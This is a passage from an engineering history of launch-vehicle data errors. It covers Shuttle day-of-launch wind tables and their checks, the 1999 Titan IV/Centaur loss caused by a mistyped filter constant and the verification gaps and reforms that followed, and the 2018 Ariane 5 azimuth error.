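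The Boeing team did not receive the read-back, so it could confirm that a set of tables was safe but not that this set was in the Orbiter. If the guidance officer had mistakenly sent an earlier version of the tables and compared the memory with that same version, the memory would have matched. The engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room might have noticed the mistake if they had the right version. The mass memory check five days before launch guarded better against this kind of mistake because two organizations made the comparison.

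The normal process allowed one set of tables per launch attempt, and engineers did not replace it when data from a later balloon made a slightly better design possible. This limit was mainly procedural, since Santiago describes a way to change the values again by returning the computers to an earlier mode. The limit was sensible because another update would have required all the same checks with less time to do them.

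After the transmission, the teams could only approve or stop the flight, not adjust the design. The officer gave a final verdict half an hour before launch. Staff at Marshall Space Flight Center kept monitoring the wind. Decker and Leach's *Assessment of atmospheric winds aloft during NASA Space Shuttle Program day-of-launch operations* describes how they compared the wind's shear and changes over time with a database of design winds. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA added a quick test for the last hour before launch, when there might be no time for a full simulation. The launch was called off if the current wind differed too much from the design wind.

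### Certifying the method in advance

The time between the balloon at 4 hours 50 minutes and the transmission was too short for an ordinary I-load patch, so the exact values went to the Orbiter without the mission-level tests done on the rest of the load. NASA had instead certified the method that produced the values and the range of flights that could result.

For this certification, the teams ran the design process on many measured winds from every month. Engineers for the vehicle's various systems could then check that their equipment would tolerate the resulting range of trajectories. On launch day, the teams only had to show that the new design fell within that range and that the day's predicted loads were acceptable. The reasoning resembles IBM's case for changing polynomial coefficients without much retesting, but it is stronger because a simulation also tested the complete set of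 new values together in the actual wind.

The procedure still depended on the certified range covering everything important, but the range did not adequately cover the loads on the struts at the rear of the boosters. When investigators reconstructed Columbia's last launch, they found that these loads had come close to their certified limit during the roll just after liftoff. NASA then added a rule for that part of the flight, along with the late balloon to check it.

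Harrington counts 66 consecutive launches with the same method, up to the last Shuttle flight in July 2011, and describes the structural loads as well within the vehicle's capability. This is good evidence that the process worked in normal use, though it comes from engineers who helped run it. It is weaker evidence of how the checks would have handled a serious design error, because the account includes no such case. NASA evidently trusted the approach enough to develop a similar process for its next large rocket, the Space Launch System. For that rocket's first flight, in November 2022, the predicted loads were acceptable for every launch opportunity in the window (Allgood and Decker, 2023, *Space Launch System Day of Launch Loads for Artemis I*).

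### More values by uplink

For more than half of the programme's thirty years, engineers could transmit only a few ascent values on launch day. Apart from the first-stage tables, these were mainly targets for the orbital plane and for the engine burns that completed the climb to orbit. Picka and Glenn describe three operational increments that expanded the list. Increment 26 added values for firing the orbital manoeuvring engines during the second stage, which improved performance. Increment 28 added the masses that guidance used, the throttle limits and the timing of propellant dumps in an abort. Increment 29, which first flew on STS-110 in April 2002, added the target speed and flight path angle at main engine cutoff, and more values for aborts.

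These additions suited changes that came up some weeks before launch, such as a heavier payload. Engineers could now let such changes accumulate and deal with them together in a "late design cycle" that began 30 days before launch, instead of issuing an I-load patch each time a change made a value unsuitable. They spent two weeks redesigning the values. The systems integration organization then had two weeks to independently verify and review the results before certifying the flight.

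The late design cycle replaced many of the patches. It saved a lot of work and avoided designing the same value several times, but fewer late values went through the avionics laboratory before they flew. The independent engineers had two weeks to examine these values, but only hours to examine the wind-dependent tables. The comparison of the mass memory five days before launch could not cover I-loads that controllers would overwrite later, so the read-back on launch day became the last check of those values in the computers.

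## How one wrong constant lost a Titan IV's satellite in 1999

For the Shuttle, two organizations built each flight load separately and compared the results bit for bit. The Titan IV/Centaur's data depended much more on one engineer, who assembled the constants for the load tape and typed some of them by hand. He got one exponent wrong, which caused the loss of a US Air Force satellite.

The Titan IV launched heavy military payloads, and the Centaur was an optional upper stage with its own engines and guidance. On 30 April 1999 the two lifted off from Cape Canaveral with the third satellite of Milstar, a system for secure, jam-resistant military communications. The Centaur had a good record on the Titan IV. Jonathan's Space Report (1999), a newsletter by Jonathan McDowell of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, lists ten earlier flights on which it succeeded and none on which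 it failed. (An eleventh Centaur never got the chance to operate, because its Titan exploded.)

Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the prime contractor, wrote the flight control software that steered the Centaur. Honeywell wrote the software for the Inertial Measurement System, which processed measurements of the vehicle's motion. The two companies shared responsibility for the wrong constant, since Honeywell's software used it but Lockheed Martin's engineers chose its value and put it on the tape. Most of the details about the constant and the flight come from Leveson's account, which draws on the Air Force's formal accident report, written by J. G. Pavlovich in 1999.

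### From the memo to the tape

On 23 December 1997, Lockheed Martin's Control Dynamics group sent the company's Centaur Flight Software group a memo. It listed the correct values for the first 30 of a set of constants called I1 and left space for ten more that another group would supply later. The memo also gave the location of an electronic file containing the first 30, but it did not specify whether the software group should work from the memo or the file.

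The software group began building the database for the tape in early February 1999, more than thirteen months later. One engineer had to merge over 700 constants, which had reached the group at different times, in different formats and sometimes in several versions. He could copy some from electronic files but had to type others in from paper memos.

When he looked for the file named in the memo, it was no longer there. He started instead from another file, in which he had to change only five I1 values. All five belonged to the roll rate filter, a short calculation that smoothed measurements of how fast the Centaur was turning about its long axis. This was a sensible way to minimize typing, but asking Control Dynamics to resend the missing file might have avoided the typing altogether. Nothing required him to ask. The company had no documented process for merging the constants and left the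 method to his discretion.

The constant I1(25) should have been −1.992476, or −0.1992476 × 10¹ in the exponent form computers often print. The engineer either typed 0 for the exponent or left it out, so the database held −0.1992476, a tenth of the intended value. By the definitions used for data faults, this was a copying error, because the memo had the correct value.

Officials and journalists at first described the error as a misplaced decimal point. Keith Hall, the head of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, used that phrase before a congressional committee in June 1999, according to Energy Daily's *NRO Blames Human Error For Launch Mishaps* (1999). The error was in fact a wrong exponent, which had the same effect on the value but was easier to overlook because all seven significant digits were correct and in the right order. The engineer who compared the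 printout with the memo missed the error, and no later check caught it. It was still on the tape when staff first loaded the tape on 14 April.

### How a tenfold error nearly zeroed the roll rate

Liquid fuel sloshes in a satellite's tanks, and each swing pushes on the vehicle. For Milstar, the frequency of concern was 4 radians per second, or about one swing every 1.6 seconds. An autopilot that reacts to this wobble wastes propellant opposing a motion that is about to reverse, and it may push in time with the fuel and make the sloshing worse. The roll rate filter was supposed to remove motion at that frequency and pass on the slower turning that the autopilot needed to correct.

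The filter had five constants, the same number as a standard second-order digital filter. At each step, such a filter combines the latest measurement with the two before it and with its own last two outputs:

*y*ₙ = *b*₀*x*ₙ + *b*₁*x*ₙ₋₁ + *b*₂*x*ₙ₋₂ − *a*₁*y*ₙ₋₁ − *a*₂*y*ₙ₋₂

In this formula, *x* is the measured roll rate, *y* is the filtered one, and *n* counts the steps. If the vehicle turns at a constant rate, all the *x* values are equal, and the output settles at a constant value too:

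*y* = *x* · (*b*₀ + *b*₁ + *b*₂) / (1 + *a*₁ + *a*₂)

Leveson's account does not include the Centaur's equations or the other four constants, so this example is only an illustration. It assumes that I1(25) was *a*₁ and that *a*₂ was 0.99887. It also assumes that the three *b* constants added up to 0.006394, which makes the correct filter pass a steady roll rate through unchanged. In the example, the vehicle is rolling at 2 degrees per second.

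| | Correct constant | Constant on the tape |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | −1.992476 | −0.1992476 |
| *a*₂ (assumed) | 0.99887 | 0.99887 |
| 1 + *a*₁ + *a*₂ | 0.0064 | 1.80 |
| Filtered roll rate, degrees per second | 2.000 | 0.007 |

The constant is wrong by only a factor of ten, but the output falls to about 1/280 of the correct value because the correct divisor is a small difference between much larger numbers. With the correct constant, 1 and *a*₂ add up to 1.99887, and *a*₁ cancels nearly all of it. The wrong constant cancels only a tenth as much, so the divisor becomes 280 times larger. Even a 0.1 percent reduction in the magnitude of *a*₁ would reduce the output by almost a quarter.

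The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed value of *a*₂. A second-order filter is stable only if *a*₂ is less than 1 and the divisor is greater than 0. With the correct *a*₁, *a*₂ must therefore lie between 0.992476 and 1, and for any value in that range the error reduces the output by a factor of at least 239. The filter also remains stable with the wrong constant, so its output doesn't grow without limit. Such growth might have been easier to notice than a number close to zero.

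I1(25) was probably *a*₁, or at least played the same part in the calculation. Filters that work at frequencies far below their sampling rate have an *a*₁ close to −2. In a filter designed to block one frequency, *b*₁ can also be close to −2, but the same error in *b*₁ would have made the output much too large, whereas the accident report, as Leveson quotes it, found that the wrong constant "zeroed any roll rate data".

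Craig (2010), in the NASA Launch Services Program slides *Some Experience with Rockets on Software Quality & Integration*, instead calls the constant a "roll sensor gain" and says the Centaur spun itself at a rate ten times too high. A tenfold error in the constant would have that effect if the constant simply multiplied the measurement. The accident report's finding of a zeroed roll rate fits a filter constant better, and Craig was summarizing the case in a few lines for a general talk.

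### Three burns

The Centaur was supposed to burn its engines three times over about six hours. The first burn would put it into a parking orbit of 170 by 190 kilometres, and the second into a long ellipse reaching geosynchronous altitude, about 22,300 miles (35,900 kilometres). The third would make the orbit circular at that altitude, where a satellite takes one day to go round the Earth.

The first burn began about nine minutes after liftoff. The measurement system was sending the flight control software a roll rate of zero or nearly zero, however fast the vehicle was actually rolling. An autopilot normally needs both the vehicle's distance from the desired angle and its rate of turn. If the Centaur were 10 degrees short of the right angle and already turning towards it at 5 degrees per second, an autopilot with the correct rate would soon begin to slow the turn. With a rate of zero, it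 would keep pushing until the vehicle had overshot, and then do the same in the other direction. This would explain why the Centaur failed to reach the planned roll angle and began to roll back and forth, though Leveson does not give its control equations.

The rolling made the fuel in the Centaur's tanks slosh, which pushed on the vehicle unpredictably and disturbed the flow of fuel to the engines. The filter, which was meant to protect the vehicle from the effects of sloshing, had helped cause this sloshing. By the end of the burn, about 11 minutes and 35 seconds after liftoff, the oscillation was also affecting pitch and yaw. Because the tumbling and sloshing had altered the vehicle's acceleration, the flight control software miscalculated when to stop the engines and shut them down early. The Centaur fell short of its intended speed and entered the wrong parking orbit.

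The Centaur began its first coast tumbling, when it should have been rolling in a controlled way to even out its temperature and settling its propellants at the bottom of the tanks for the next burn. The flight control software used the Reaction Control System, a set of small hydrazine thrusters, to steady it. The thrusters brought pitch and yaw under control late in the parking orbit, but the vehicle continued to oscillate in roll. By then they had used almost 85 percent of their hydrazine, with two burns still to come.

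The second burn began 1 hour, 6 minutes and 28 seconds after liftoff. The Centaur had turned to the proper attitude for it, which suggests that the software still had usable orientation data and mainly lacked the roll rate. Once the engines were running, the roll oscillation returned and grew, and it did more damage than in the first burn because this one was longer. The roll commands eventually became so large that they saturated the pitch and yaw channels, leaving too little control for those axes. About two minutes into the burn, the software lost control of pitch and yaw as well, and the Centaur tumbled until the engines stopped. Because the thrust kept changing direction, it added little useful speed, and the vehicle never reached its transfer orbit.

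The thrusters fired again to stop the tumbling during the second coast and ran out of hydrazine about 12 minutes after the burn ended. From then on, the Centaur could not steady itself. The third burn began 2 hours, 34 minutes and 15 seconds after liftoff, earlier than planned, and was too short. The vehicle tumbled throughout the burn.

Accounts differ on when the satellite separated. Leveson puts it about two hours after the start of the third burn, which would be more than four and a half hours after liftoff. Jonathan's Space Report, published six days after the launch, puts it at 19:00 UTC, two and a half hours after liftoff. The earlier time is probably closer, because Leveson also reports that controllers tried to contact the satellite for about three hours before they gained control of it, 6 hours and 14 minutes after liftoff. If they started trying after separation, the satellite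 had separated from the Centaur by about 3 hours and 14 minutes after liftoff.

The tumbling had damaged the satellite, and the controllers could not have saved the mission. The Air Force declared it a failure on 4 May. Staff then moved the satellite to an orbit where it would not interfere with others and shut it down on 10 May. The satellite itself appears to have worked as designed.

### The orbit and the cost

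Leveson gives the achieved orbit as 549 by 3,347 miles, or about 880 by 5,390 kilometres. Jonathan's Space Report gave an early figure of 740 by 5,000 kilometres. *Spacecraft information*, an online tracking page, shows the empty Centaur stage in an orbit of 716 by 5,149 kilometres in January 2026. The stage had no hydrazine left after the flight, so its orbit can have changed only slowly, and the early figure is probably near the orbit at separation. Leveson's higher figure might describe the satellite after controllers had moved it.

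None of these orbits was useful for Milstar. The satellite needed to circle the Earth once a day to stay over the same part of the world, but the Centaur stage circles it about every two and a half hours and reaches only about a seventh of the intended altitude.

The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher $433 million, for a total of roughly $1.23 billion. Craig puts the payload alone at $1 billion and notes that the Air Force had no insurance for it. Aviation Week's *MURPHY'S LAW* called the failure the costliest launch accident in Cape Canaveral's history, while Leveson says it is believed to be one of the most costly losses of an unmanned mission there. It was the third Titan IV mission in a row to fail, each for a different reason. Officials put the combined loss at nearly $3 billion in the U.S. Air Force news release *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999).

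### Why the filter was still there

The Centaur did not need the roll rate filter on this flight. Early in the design of the first Milstar satellite, its manufacturer had asked Lockheed Martin to filter out motion at 4 radians per second. The manufacturer later told Lockheed Martin that this was unnecessary. Lockheed Martin still kept the filter for the first Milstar flight and the ones after it, and the accident report gives consistency as the only reason.

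The decision to keep the filter had some merit. Removing it would have changed how the Centaur responded to its own motion, and engineers would have had to analyse and test the new behaviour. The first two Milstar launches, in 1994 and 1995, had succeeded with the filter in place, so leaving it alone must have looked like the cautious choice.

But keeping the code meant that someone had to get five more constants onto the tape correctly for every Milstar mission, even though the filter offered no benefit. The filter and its constants had remained after the requirement for them was gone, which Leveson treats as an example of "asynchronous evolution", where one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not.

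Lockheed Martin might have been able to disable the filter without changing the code. A standard second-order filter passes each measurement through unchanged if *b*₀ is 1 and the other four constants are 0. Engineers would still have had to test the Centaur's behaviour with those values, but a 1 and four 0s are much easier to type and check than a seven-digit number with an exponent.

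## Why no check on the Titan IV caught the wrong constant

Leveson describes the checks on the Centaur's software and constants as very comprehensive and thorough. But only two of them involved the wrong number before the tape went into the vehicle. The others used a correct or standard value instead, or did not involve the numbers.

Lockheed Martin tested the software in its laboratory. Analex, the independent verification and validation contractor, worked on it from offices in Denver and Cleveland.

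| Check | Value of I1(25) involved | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Design engineer compares the memo with a printout | −1.992476 and −0.1992476 | He compared them by eye, in different number formats |
| Quality assurance checks the paperwork | None | Staff verified signatures and checksums |
| Lockheed Martin's laboratory tests the combined software | −1.992476 | The constants came from a simulation file |
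| Analex-Denver runs simulations | A default value | Engineers did not use the tape's constants |
| Analex-Denver checks the data | −0.1992476 | The value was in range, and both sides of the comparison had the same error |
| Analex-Cleveland reviews the autopilot design | −1.992476 | Nobody sent it the tape's constants |

### Checks on the typed numbers

The flight software engineer's supervisor did not check the values the engineer had typed, and no documented procedure required anyone to verify how he had built the file. The only other person who looked at the filter values was the Control Dynamics engineer who had designed them. When the tape was ready, he went to the software group's offices and compared a printout of the tape's constants with the list in the memo.

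The two documents used different decimal and exponent formats, so he couldn't compare the values character by character. Suppose the memo gave −1.992476 and the printout gave −0.1992476E+00, where E+00 is the exponent. The digits match and the decimal point is expected to be in a different place, so the only sign of the error is the exponent, which should be +01. He had to cross-check three values for each constant and could easily have missed this before he signed the report.

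He also didn't know that the electronic file where he had stored his values had disappeared, or that a colleague had retyped five of them, so he had less reason to look for typing errors. He was unaware, too, that nobody would run the tape's constants in a simulation before launch. His supervisor did not review the sign-off report, and no later formal check compared the filter constants on the tape with the design.

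Lockheed Martin's software quality assurance staff then verified that the report had all the proper signatures, verified checksums, and stamped the finished products. A signature shows that someone accepts responsibility for a check, not whether it was done well, and a matching checksum does not show that the values are right. The staff were following a plan that Lockheed Martin had adapted from an older General Dynamics plan and updated to comply with ISO 9001, a quality management standard. Under this plan, they mainly checked that people had completed each step, while the engineers were responsible for the correctness of the constants.

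### Tests that used other numbers

Honeywell tested the measurement software it had written, but it didn't have the load tape. Lockheed Martin's Flight Analogous Simulation Test (FAST) laboratory ran Honeywell's software together with the flight control software. This was the closest any test came to flight conditions, but the laboratory took the filter constants from a simulation file that contained the correct design values, so it never ran the software with the wrong constant.

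The simulation lab was built with the ability to run the actual flight values, but the engineers working there in 1999 didn't know this because the knowledge had been lost as the companies merged and reorganized. Leveson reports that they would have caught the error if they had used those values before launch.

Analex-Denver was responsible for checking that the software correctly implemented the autopilot design. Its engineers used default filter constants because they thought their simulation could not properly validate the real ones. It was a *rigid-body* simulation, which treats the vehicle as a solid object, so it presumably left out the fuel sloshing whose effects the filter was meant to remove. It therefore probably couldn't show whether the filter worked well. But the wrong constant also blocked ordinary slow rolling, which a rigid-body simulation can include. After the loss, Analex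 found that a run with the actual constants would have exposed the error.

A separate data check by Analex-Denver did cover the real constants. It confirmed that they were within range, and the wrong I1(25) passed. This is unsurprising, because −0.1992476 is an ordinary value for a filter constant. If I1(25) was the constant *a*₁ in a standard second-order filter, any value between −2 and 2 could belong to some stable filter.

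A limit on the combined effect of the five constants would have worked much better. In the earlier illustrative numbers for the Centaur, the correct filter passes all of a steady roll rate, and the wrong one passes less than 1 percent. A check that the filter passes between 90 and 110 percent of a steady roll rate would have rejected the tape without any simulation. Craig recommends "simple sanity tests" of this general kind, which isolate one function at a time.

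Analex-Denver also made a bit-for-bit comparison. Lockheed Martin had generated the reference values, called the "truth baseline", from the constants in the sign-off report, so the firing tables that Analex used for the comparison already contained −0.1992476. The values matched because Analex was comparing this number with the same number in a different format. The Shuttle's two separate builds would have exposed a typing mistake in either one. The Titan comparison could detect only changes made after the reference values were generated, and the mistake had been made before then.

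Analex-Cleveland verified the autopilot design using an analysis report that listed the constant as −1.992476, and it correctly found the design sound. Its assignment did not include checking the values on the tape.

Analex therefore had the right number in one office and the wrong number in another. Comparing Cleveland's report with Denver's tables would have revealed the error, but nobody was assigned to do it. According to Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the Denver office didn't know that Cleveland was verifying only the design. Denver also didn't know that an engineer had typed some of the values in its baseline by hand.

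### Low roll rates on the launch pad

The wrong constant began to have a visible effect while the rocket was still on the ground. A rocket on the launch pad turns with the Earth, which rotates about 15 degrees an hour. At the Cape's latitude, an upright rocket's sensors should measure about 7 degrees an hour of this as roll. In a standard second-order filter, the wrong constant would weaken a steady reading by a factor of at least 239. If the Titan's filter was of this kind, the software would have reported 0.03 degrees an hour or less.

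About a week before launch, Lockheed Martin's staff at the Cape noticed that the roll rates from the filter were much lower than they expected. They consulted the company's Product Integrity Engineers, who were responsible for particular parts of the hardware and software. These engineers couldn't explain the readings either, and told the staff to call the designers in Denver.

On Friday 23 April, a guidance engineer phoned the head of the Control Dynamics section and left a voicemail saying that the roll rate had changed significantly with the latest filter coefficients. She asked him to call her or her supervisor. She also emailed the supervisor, who was on vacation until Monday.

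The head of the section listened to the message with the engineer who had designed the constants and signed off the printout. They called the supervisor at the Cape, who had just returned and couldn't find the email. By the time the supervisor called back, the design engineer had left the room. The section head told him to expect a change in the roll rate because the tape loaded on 14 April had changed the filter values, and both accepted this explanation.

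The explanation was partly correct, because the new tape had caused the change, but it did not account for its size. The filter was supposed to let slow motion through, and the Earth's rotation is very slow and steady, so correct new constants should have left that reading almost unchanged.

Anyone who looked at the figures with this in mind would probably have seen the problem, but the Denver engineers did not ask for a copy of the data. They also never spoke to the guidance engineer, although her message contained a very good clue that pointed to the filter coefficients. The coefficients had changed, while the vehicle and the pad had stayed the same.

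On launch day, an engineer with the Third Space Launch Squadron, the Air Force unit that managed launch operations, also noticed the low roll rates and ran a program to check whether the gyroscopes were sensing the Earth's rotation. The check correctly showed that they were, but the program had filtered their measurements with default constants instead of those on the tape. The launch-site staff apparently didn't know this. If they had, the check could have led them to the fault, because a normal reading with default constants and a low reading with the tape's constants meant that the tape was the problem.

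Another squadron engineer saw the low rate when the service tower rolled back from the rocket, but had no instructions to review the data and no reference value for comparison. Craig describes the error as detectable from the prelaunch data, which he calls "in specification but out of family", meaning that the readings were within the permitted limits but unlike those from normal vehicles. Engineers can recognize such readings only if they know the normal values, which the squadron had not given its staff.

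### Why people dismissed the warnings

The people who saw the low rates did not understand the filter. Leveson writes that only the control dynamics engineers who had designed the constants knew how they worked or what filtering the roll rate to zero would do. These engineers were in Denver and believed the tape had already passed a full set of tests, which made it easy to attribute an unexpected reading to a known change. The people at the Cape had referred the question to the experts and received an answer, so they had some reason to stop worrying.

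The low roll rate was a warning, but staff were unsure how to report, analyse or track it because they regarded it as a "concern" and not a "deviation". The accident report did not define these terms, but the label seems to have meant that nobody had to prove the explanation for the low rate before closing the matter. The Shuttle's ascent designers had a stricter rule for closing their anomaly reports.

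The Mars Climate Orbiter project had the same weakness. NASA lost the spacecraft in 1999 when it came in too low over Mars because some of its ground data were in English instead of metric units. Its navigators had noticed discrepancies but reported them only informally, often by email instead of through the official problem-reporting system. Leveson argues that making a formal report need not be much harder than adding another recipient to an email. That seems a sensible remedy, because the guidance engineer on the Titan had already written the message.

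Leveson also suggests that complacency about software contributed to the dismissal. This is plausible, but she acknowledges that the accident report did not investigate it. The evidence is much stronger for the default constants in the launch-day check and the data that no one requested.

### An unowned process

The investigators could not identify anyone responsible for the whole process of creating, checking and controlling the constants. Several people understood their own parts of the process, but the gaps seemed harmless to them because they were mistaken about the other parts. The software group thought the independent testers were using the tape's constants. The design engineer thought his electronic values had gone straight onto the tape. Honeywell's software used the constants, but most of the Lockheed Martin staff and outside checkers focused on Lockheed Martin's flight control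 software and knew little about Honeywell's.

The engineers who designed the process early in the Titan/Centaur programme had much of the knowledge that was later missing. Many of them left during mergers and restructuring involving Lockheed, Martin Marietta and General Dynamics, or as the Titan IV's design work ended. Their departure helps explain why nobody in the FAST laboratory knew it could run the flight values, and why nobody noticed that the overall plan included no test of the tape.

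The government was also watching less closely. The Air Force's Titan office had nobody permanently assigned to the Centaur's software. Since 1994, it had more than halved the Aerospace Corporation's support for monitoring software development. The office had decided to spend its resources on hardware because the software was "mature, stable, and had not experienced problems in the past".

At the same time, the Air Force was moving from "oversight" of the contractor's tasks to "insight" into its processes, but had not clearly defined what its staff should now do. The launch-site squadron's plan for the new approach was still a draft, and the engineers who remained after staff cuts used their own judgment about which data to watch. The Defense Contract Management Command, which also monitored the contractor for the government, had approved the incomplete plan for independent checking. Its software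 staff did not know that an engineer had typed the filter constants by hand.

Lockheed Martin's quality assurance engineers based their risk analysis on how often each area had caused trouble on past launches. They rated the generation of constants as low risk because it had caused none. This was a poor inference from a small number of flights. If one flight in ten had a fatal error in its constants, there would still be about a 35 percent chance of ten flights in a row without one. The method also ignored how much damage an error could do, even though a single wrong value among more than 700 constants could cause the loss of the mission.

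### Two explanations and their remedies

The simplest explanation is that someone made a typing error, or "misplaced a decimal point", as the Los Angeles Times (1999) put it that September. This explanation suggests easy remedies, any of which might have saved the satellite. The software group could have copied constants by computer, had two people enter any that needed typing, or printed both lists in the same format.

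Leveson objects to stopping there. Her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to enforce limits on how a system behaves, not as the last event in a chain of failures. The analyst starts with the vehicle and works up through the engineers, managers and government offices. At each level, the analyst identifies the rule that should have kept the system safe, why it didn't hold, and what people wrongly believed about the parts they controlled. For the independent checkers, for example, the rule was to test the software and constants as flown. They broke it because they thought they couldn't use the real constants, and because they didn't know where their reference values had come from.

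The official investigators attributed the loss to a failed process of software development, testing and quality assurance, which did not detect and correct a human error. Leveson praises them for this, but asks further questions about coordination and points out that their report mentions no hazard analysis. Her remedies include a defined process for building the tape, a redesigned programme of independent checks, special controls on critical data, and better reporting and clearer roles at the launch site.

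Changing the error slightly helps compare the explanations. If the engineer had typed all five filter constants correctly but left an out-of-date value unchanged in the older file, better typing would not have helped, because nobody had typed the bad number. A computer comparison with the complete design list would have found it, and a simulation with the real tape might have, if the value had a large enough effect. If the Control Dynamics group had designed a bad constant and everyone had copied it perfectly, a typing check could not have caught it, but Analex-Cleveland might have.

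Leveson's explanation is therefore the better guide to preventing future losses, although some parts of it are better supported than others. The case for testing the real constants is very strong, because both the FAST laboratory and Analex-Denver would have found the error that way. The effect of the staff cuts is harder to judge. More Air Force monitors might have noticed the gap in testing, or they might have concentrated on the flight control software as everyone else did.

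Leveson's comparison of five spacecraft losses found similar organizational problems in most of them, but it did not include successful projects, where confused responsibilities and informal emails may also have been common. Blaming only the typing error is too narrow, but a very broad explanation can produce a list of reforms without showing which of them would have made a difference. On the Titan, the first reform should have been to run the actual tape in the FAST laboratory. This required no new equipment and would have protected against many errors besides a wrong exponent.

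### What changed after the loss

Lockheed Martin commissioned an independent review on 4 May 1999, the day the Air Force declared the mission a failure. Thomas Young, a former president of Martin Marietta, led the 16-member team, which examined failures across the company's space and missile business. Lockheed Martin (1999) summarized the team's recommendations that September. The team called for procedures "more resistant to human error" and a rigorous policy of testing systems as they would fly and flying them as tested. It also wanted independent checks to be complete and "truly independent", with particular attention to mission-critical events that engineers could not test in this way.

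The team also wanted managers to be more accountable for critical processes, and engineers for their own hardware and software. To preserve knowledge, it recommended planning to keep essential skills until the last Titan IV flew and using retired staff to support critical events. Young told reporters that there had been "too much emphasis" on reducing costs, according to the Los Angeles Times. Warwick reported in Flight International that the company had put the skills plan into effect and would again separate product assurance from mission success. The company had only recently combined these two functions, which handled quality control and corrective action.

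Eleven Titan IV launches remained, too few to show whether the reforms worked. The U.S. Air Force put historical launch reliability at 94 to 95 percent, and at that rate there was a better than even chance that all 11 would succeed even without the reforms.

The Air Force's Broad Area Review, led by retired general Larry Welch, covered the wider series of launch failures and made 19 recommendations. It called for clear accountability for mission success, more engineering support and, for the next generation of rockets, more oversight. This at least partly reversed the earlier move towards less supervision.

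*LVM Confidence Factor* (Conley, 2024) describes the Launch Verification Matrix, which the Aerospace Corporation developed in response to the review and which is still in use. It lists about 500 tasks for validating a rocket's design and about 200 that recur for each national security launch. Each task has a depth of effort from 0 (suspended) to 5 (complete independent modelling and analysis). At level 3, the checkers rely largely on the contractor's assumptions. The list makes it much harder for several organizations to each assume that another is doing a task, but a task can still have the wrong scope.

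The Aerospace Corporation also turned "test like you fly" from a slogan into a formal method. White, Tilney and colleagues (2010) describe how engineers use the method to assess which parts of a mission they can test under flight-like conditions and how to manage the risk of those they can't. The corporation now tests launch vehicle software on avionics equivalent to those used in flight, according to its *Software Testing, Independent Modeling, and Testbed Development*.

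More recently, the Aerospace Corporation and the US Space Force have been reducing checks where they have confidence in the contractor. By November 2024, they had assessed 177 recurring tasks for the Falcon rockets, reduced the depth of 115 and suspended four. This saves work as launches become more frequent, but it carries some of the same risk as the Titan office's decision to leave "mature" software alone.

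The new process is considerably more careful. Flight experience is only one of its six conditions, which also include design margins and adequate tests, and engineers must record any gaps in their confidence. Conley acknowledges that less detailed checking could make it harder to detect new problems and retain difficult skills. The Aerospace Corporation therefore plans to do the reduced tasks in greater depth periodically, partly to keep its engineers in practice.

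## Ariane 5 and Soyuz: values that suited the usual mission

The constant that ruined the Titan IV's mission would have been wrong on any flight, but a value can also be right for most flights and wrong for the next one. Such an error is harder to notice because the people checking the value have seen it many times before. An Ariane 5 carrying the communications satellites SES-14 and Al Yah 3 took off with such a value from Kourou, French Guiana, on 25 January 2018. Ariane 5 had completed 82 launches in a row without incident, according to SpaceNews.

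### A reference direction 20 degrees off

Ariane 5 had two inertial units, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure how the rocket turned and accelerated. These instruments measure only changes, so each unit needed a reference direction, which the *alignment azimuth* set before launch. An azimuth is a compass direction in degrees, measured clockwise from north, so 90 degrees is due east.

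Engineers used an alignment azimuth of 90 degrees for most flights towards geostationary orbit. This flight needed 70 degrees, but the units received 90. Arianespace (2018), which operated the rocket, attributes the unusual value only to the mission's "special requirements". Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) explains that the rocket had to release Al Yah 3 at a right angle to its direction of travel. Using 70 degrees would have kept one of the gyroscopes from passing its null position during the release.

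A simplified example shows what the wrong value did. Suppose the flight program has to send the rocket due east, a heading of 90 degrees, and is written for a reference direction of 70 degrees. It steers 20 degrees to the right of the reference. If the reference is actually 90 degrees, the same steering gives a heading of 110 degrees, which is 20 degrees south of east. The steering works correctly, but the rocket is off course as soon as it turns onto its heading. This fits Arianespace's finding that the path shifted 20 degrees south from the first seconds of flight.

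The heading also largely explains the orbit. A satellite's inclination *i*, the tilt of its orbit relative to the equator, depends on the launch site's latitude *φ* and the heading *A*:

cos *i* = cos *φ* · sin *A*

Kourou's launch pads are about 5.2 degrees north of the equator. A heading of 90 degrees gives an inclination of 5.2 degrees, which later steering would have reduced to the planned 3 degrees. A heading of 110 degrees gives about 20.6 degrees, the satellites' actual inclination. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the Earth's rotation and the later steering.

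### Lost contact and lost years

Controllers kept announcing normal readings as the rocket climbed. The engines were working well, and navigation data from the misaligned units would have shown the rocket on its planned path. Ground staff needed radar or another outside reference to see the deviation.

Kourou lost contact 9 minutes and 26 seconds into the flight, when the rocket left the range of the local antenna. Stations in Brazil, Ascension Island, Gabon and Kenya never picked it up because their antennas were pointing at its expected position, according to Spaceflight Now's *Investigators say erroneous navigation input led Ariane 5 rocket off course*. Nobody knew whether the satellites had survived the launch until their operators received signals from them later that night.

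Both satellites were healthy, and their orbits had nearly the right high and low points, but correcting the inclination took a lot of extra propellant. SES-14 had efficient electric thrusters and a large reserve, so it lost none of its 15-year design life. SpaceNews reported that it would need four more weeks to reach its final orbit, though Spaceflight Now put the delay at four months. Al Yah 3 had to use propellant meant for holding its position in later years. Seradata's *Al Yah 3 arrives in geostationary orbit* (2018) estimates that this shortened its planned 15-year life by six years and would lead to an insurance claim of about $78 million. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 5 VA241* (2023) puts the loss at up to half the satellite's operational life.

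The wrong heading also took the rocket close to the town of Kourou. In a French National Assembly exchange recorded in *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane*, the deputy Bastien Lachaud said that the rocket had flown over the town. Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, denied this and said that the rocket had never endangered local people because it was working perfectly.

That last argument is weak, because a rocket that is working perfectly can still fail a moment later and endanger people near its path. CNES, the French space agency, says its safety rules at Kourou protect people "whatever the launcher failure scenario is". Its flight safety team can destroy a rocket that crosses the limit of its safety corridor, but did not destroy this one. Spaceflight101's *A Bizarre Failure Scenario Emerges for Ariane 5 Mission Anomaly*, written before the inquiry reported, suggests that the team may have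 held back because the rocket was performing normally and its path beyond the launch site did not cross land. Arianespace's account of the inquiry leaves open whether the rocket crossed the limit.

### Two units with the same wrong value

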